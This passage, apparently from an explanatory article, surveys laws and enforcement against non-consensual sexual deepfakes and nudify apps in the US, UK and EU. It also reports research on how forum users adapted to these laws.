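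American enforcement has taken the same approach. About a year after the Act became law, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men with posting thousands of deepfakes, whose victims included actresses, politicians and the defendants' acquaintances, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. In June 2026 federal authorities used the Act to seize two web addresses that offered hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos of famous women. French and Italian authorities helped shut the operation down, according to CyberScoop's *US, France, and Italian authorities shut down massive deepfake porn site*.

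In September the Manhattan district attorney seized another 12 sites, which showed about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). These operations went much further than a single removal request, but they targeted galleries, so customers of nudify apps would be unaffected. Anyone who had used one of the sites to find a maker would have to look elsewhere.

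The effect of the duty to remove images within 48 hours depends on the platform. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro checked, Website A offered no way to request a removal. Website B kept a list of more than 700 people and companies whose material it had agreed not to host. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a complaint, although others may already have copied the pictures. The researchers saw no sign of removals under the Act, but their study ended in September 2025, eight months before the duty began.

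State laws cover some of what the federal Act leaves out, but not always clearly. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that several ban the "creation" of intimate deepfakes without defining who the creator is. The creator could be the customer who uploads the photograph, the app's operator or the company that trained the model.

Minnesota has tried to ban nudification technology itself. In July 2026 xAI, which makes Grok, asked a court to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt has no sympathy for xAI's owner, Elon Musk, but considers the law badly drafted (*The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, 2026). Legal experts had already warned that San Francisco's suit might provoke similar free-speech challenges. A law against publishing a fake of a particular person is easier to defend than one against software that can also make lawful pictures.

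Britain has gone furthest in criminalising this trade. Since February 2026 it has been a crime to make an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. A buyer can therefore break the law even if the seller never delivers. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, also makes it a crime to supply nudification tools.

Enforcing these laws against foreign websites will be difficult. Britain has required pornographic sites to check visitors' ages since July 2025, yet ISD found age checks on only two of the 163 nudify sites accessible from the UK. One of the busiest sites has registered companies in England and Belize, and chose Estonian law for its terms of service. The English company may help the site get card payments, but British police can also investigate it.

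Ofcom opened an investigation into two image boards in March 2026. It has also fined 4chan, which disputes Ofcom's authority. Ofcom has less power over app stores, which, unlike search engines and social networks, don't have to assess the risk of illegal content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest app stores to do so.

The EU's ban on nudification systems is only days old, so it is too early to judge its enforcement. It mainly targets the companies that supply these systems rather than people who privately order pictures.

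### Toolmakers, teachers and users who don't expect to be caught

Medeiros and colleagues criticise the Take It Down Act for leaving out most of the people who make sexual deepfakes possible. One person may write a guide to training a LoRA, a second may use it to make a LoRA of an actress, a third may request a picture of her, and a fourth may generate and post it. Only the fourth has clearly broken the Act. The Act also doesn't cover people who promote nudify apps in return for credits.

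In October 2025 a forum user asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests. Another replied that it hadn't, and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. A third had written in August that celebrity deepfakes were still legal in Britain for now. The Brooklyn arrests and the British ban on making deepfakes came later, so neither comment is a reliable guide to the law now.

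Some users did change their behaviour. One explained that a well-known maker shared his LoRAs only by torrent because he was American. Others moved to groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app that doesn't ask for a name or phone number, and one argued that the law did not technically cover sharing there. Long-standing members wrote only 8% of the posts in the thread but 34% of those that mentioned Session. The law seems to have made experienced users more careful about where they shared material, but not to have stopped them sharing it. Arrests may frighten more people than a new law does, but DDoS attacks recovered after the booter takedowns despite the fear on Hack Forums.

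Medeiros and colleagues want lawmakers to extend liability to requesters, teachers and toolmakers, but warn that overly broad rules could cause harm too. Teachers are the hardest group to define because the same instructions can produce a LoRA of an actress, a cartoon character or the person following them. A ban on tutorials would therefore affect many people who never make deepfakes. A narrower law would ban sharing models that make sexual images of named people without their consent. It would cover many of the files that circulate on 4chan, but prosecutors would still have to identify the people who share them.
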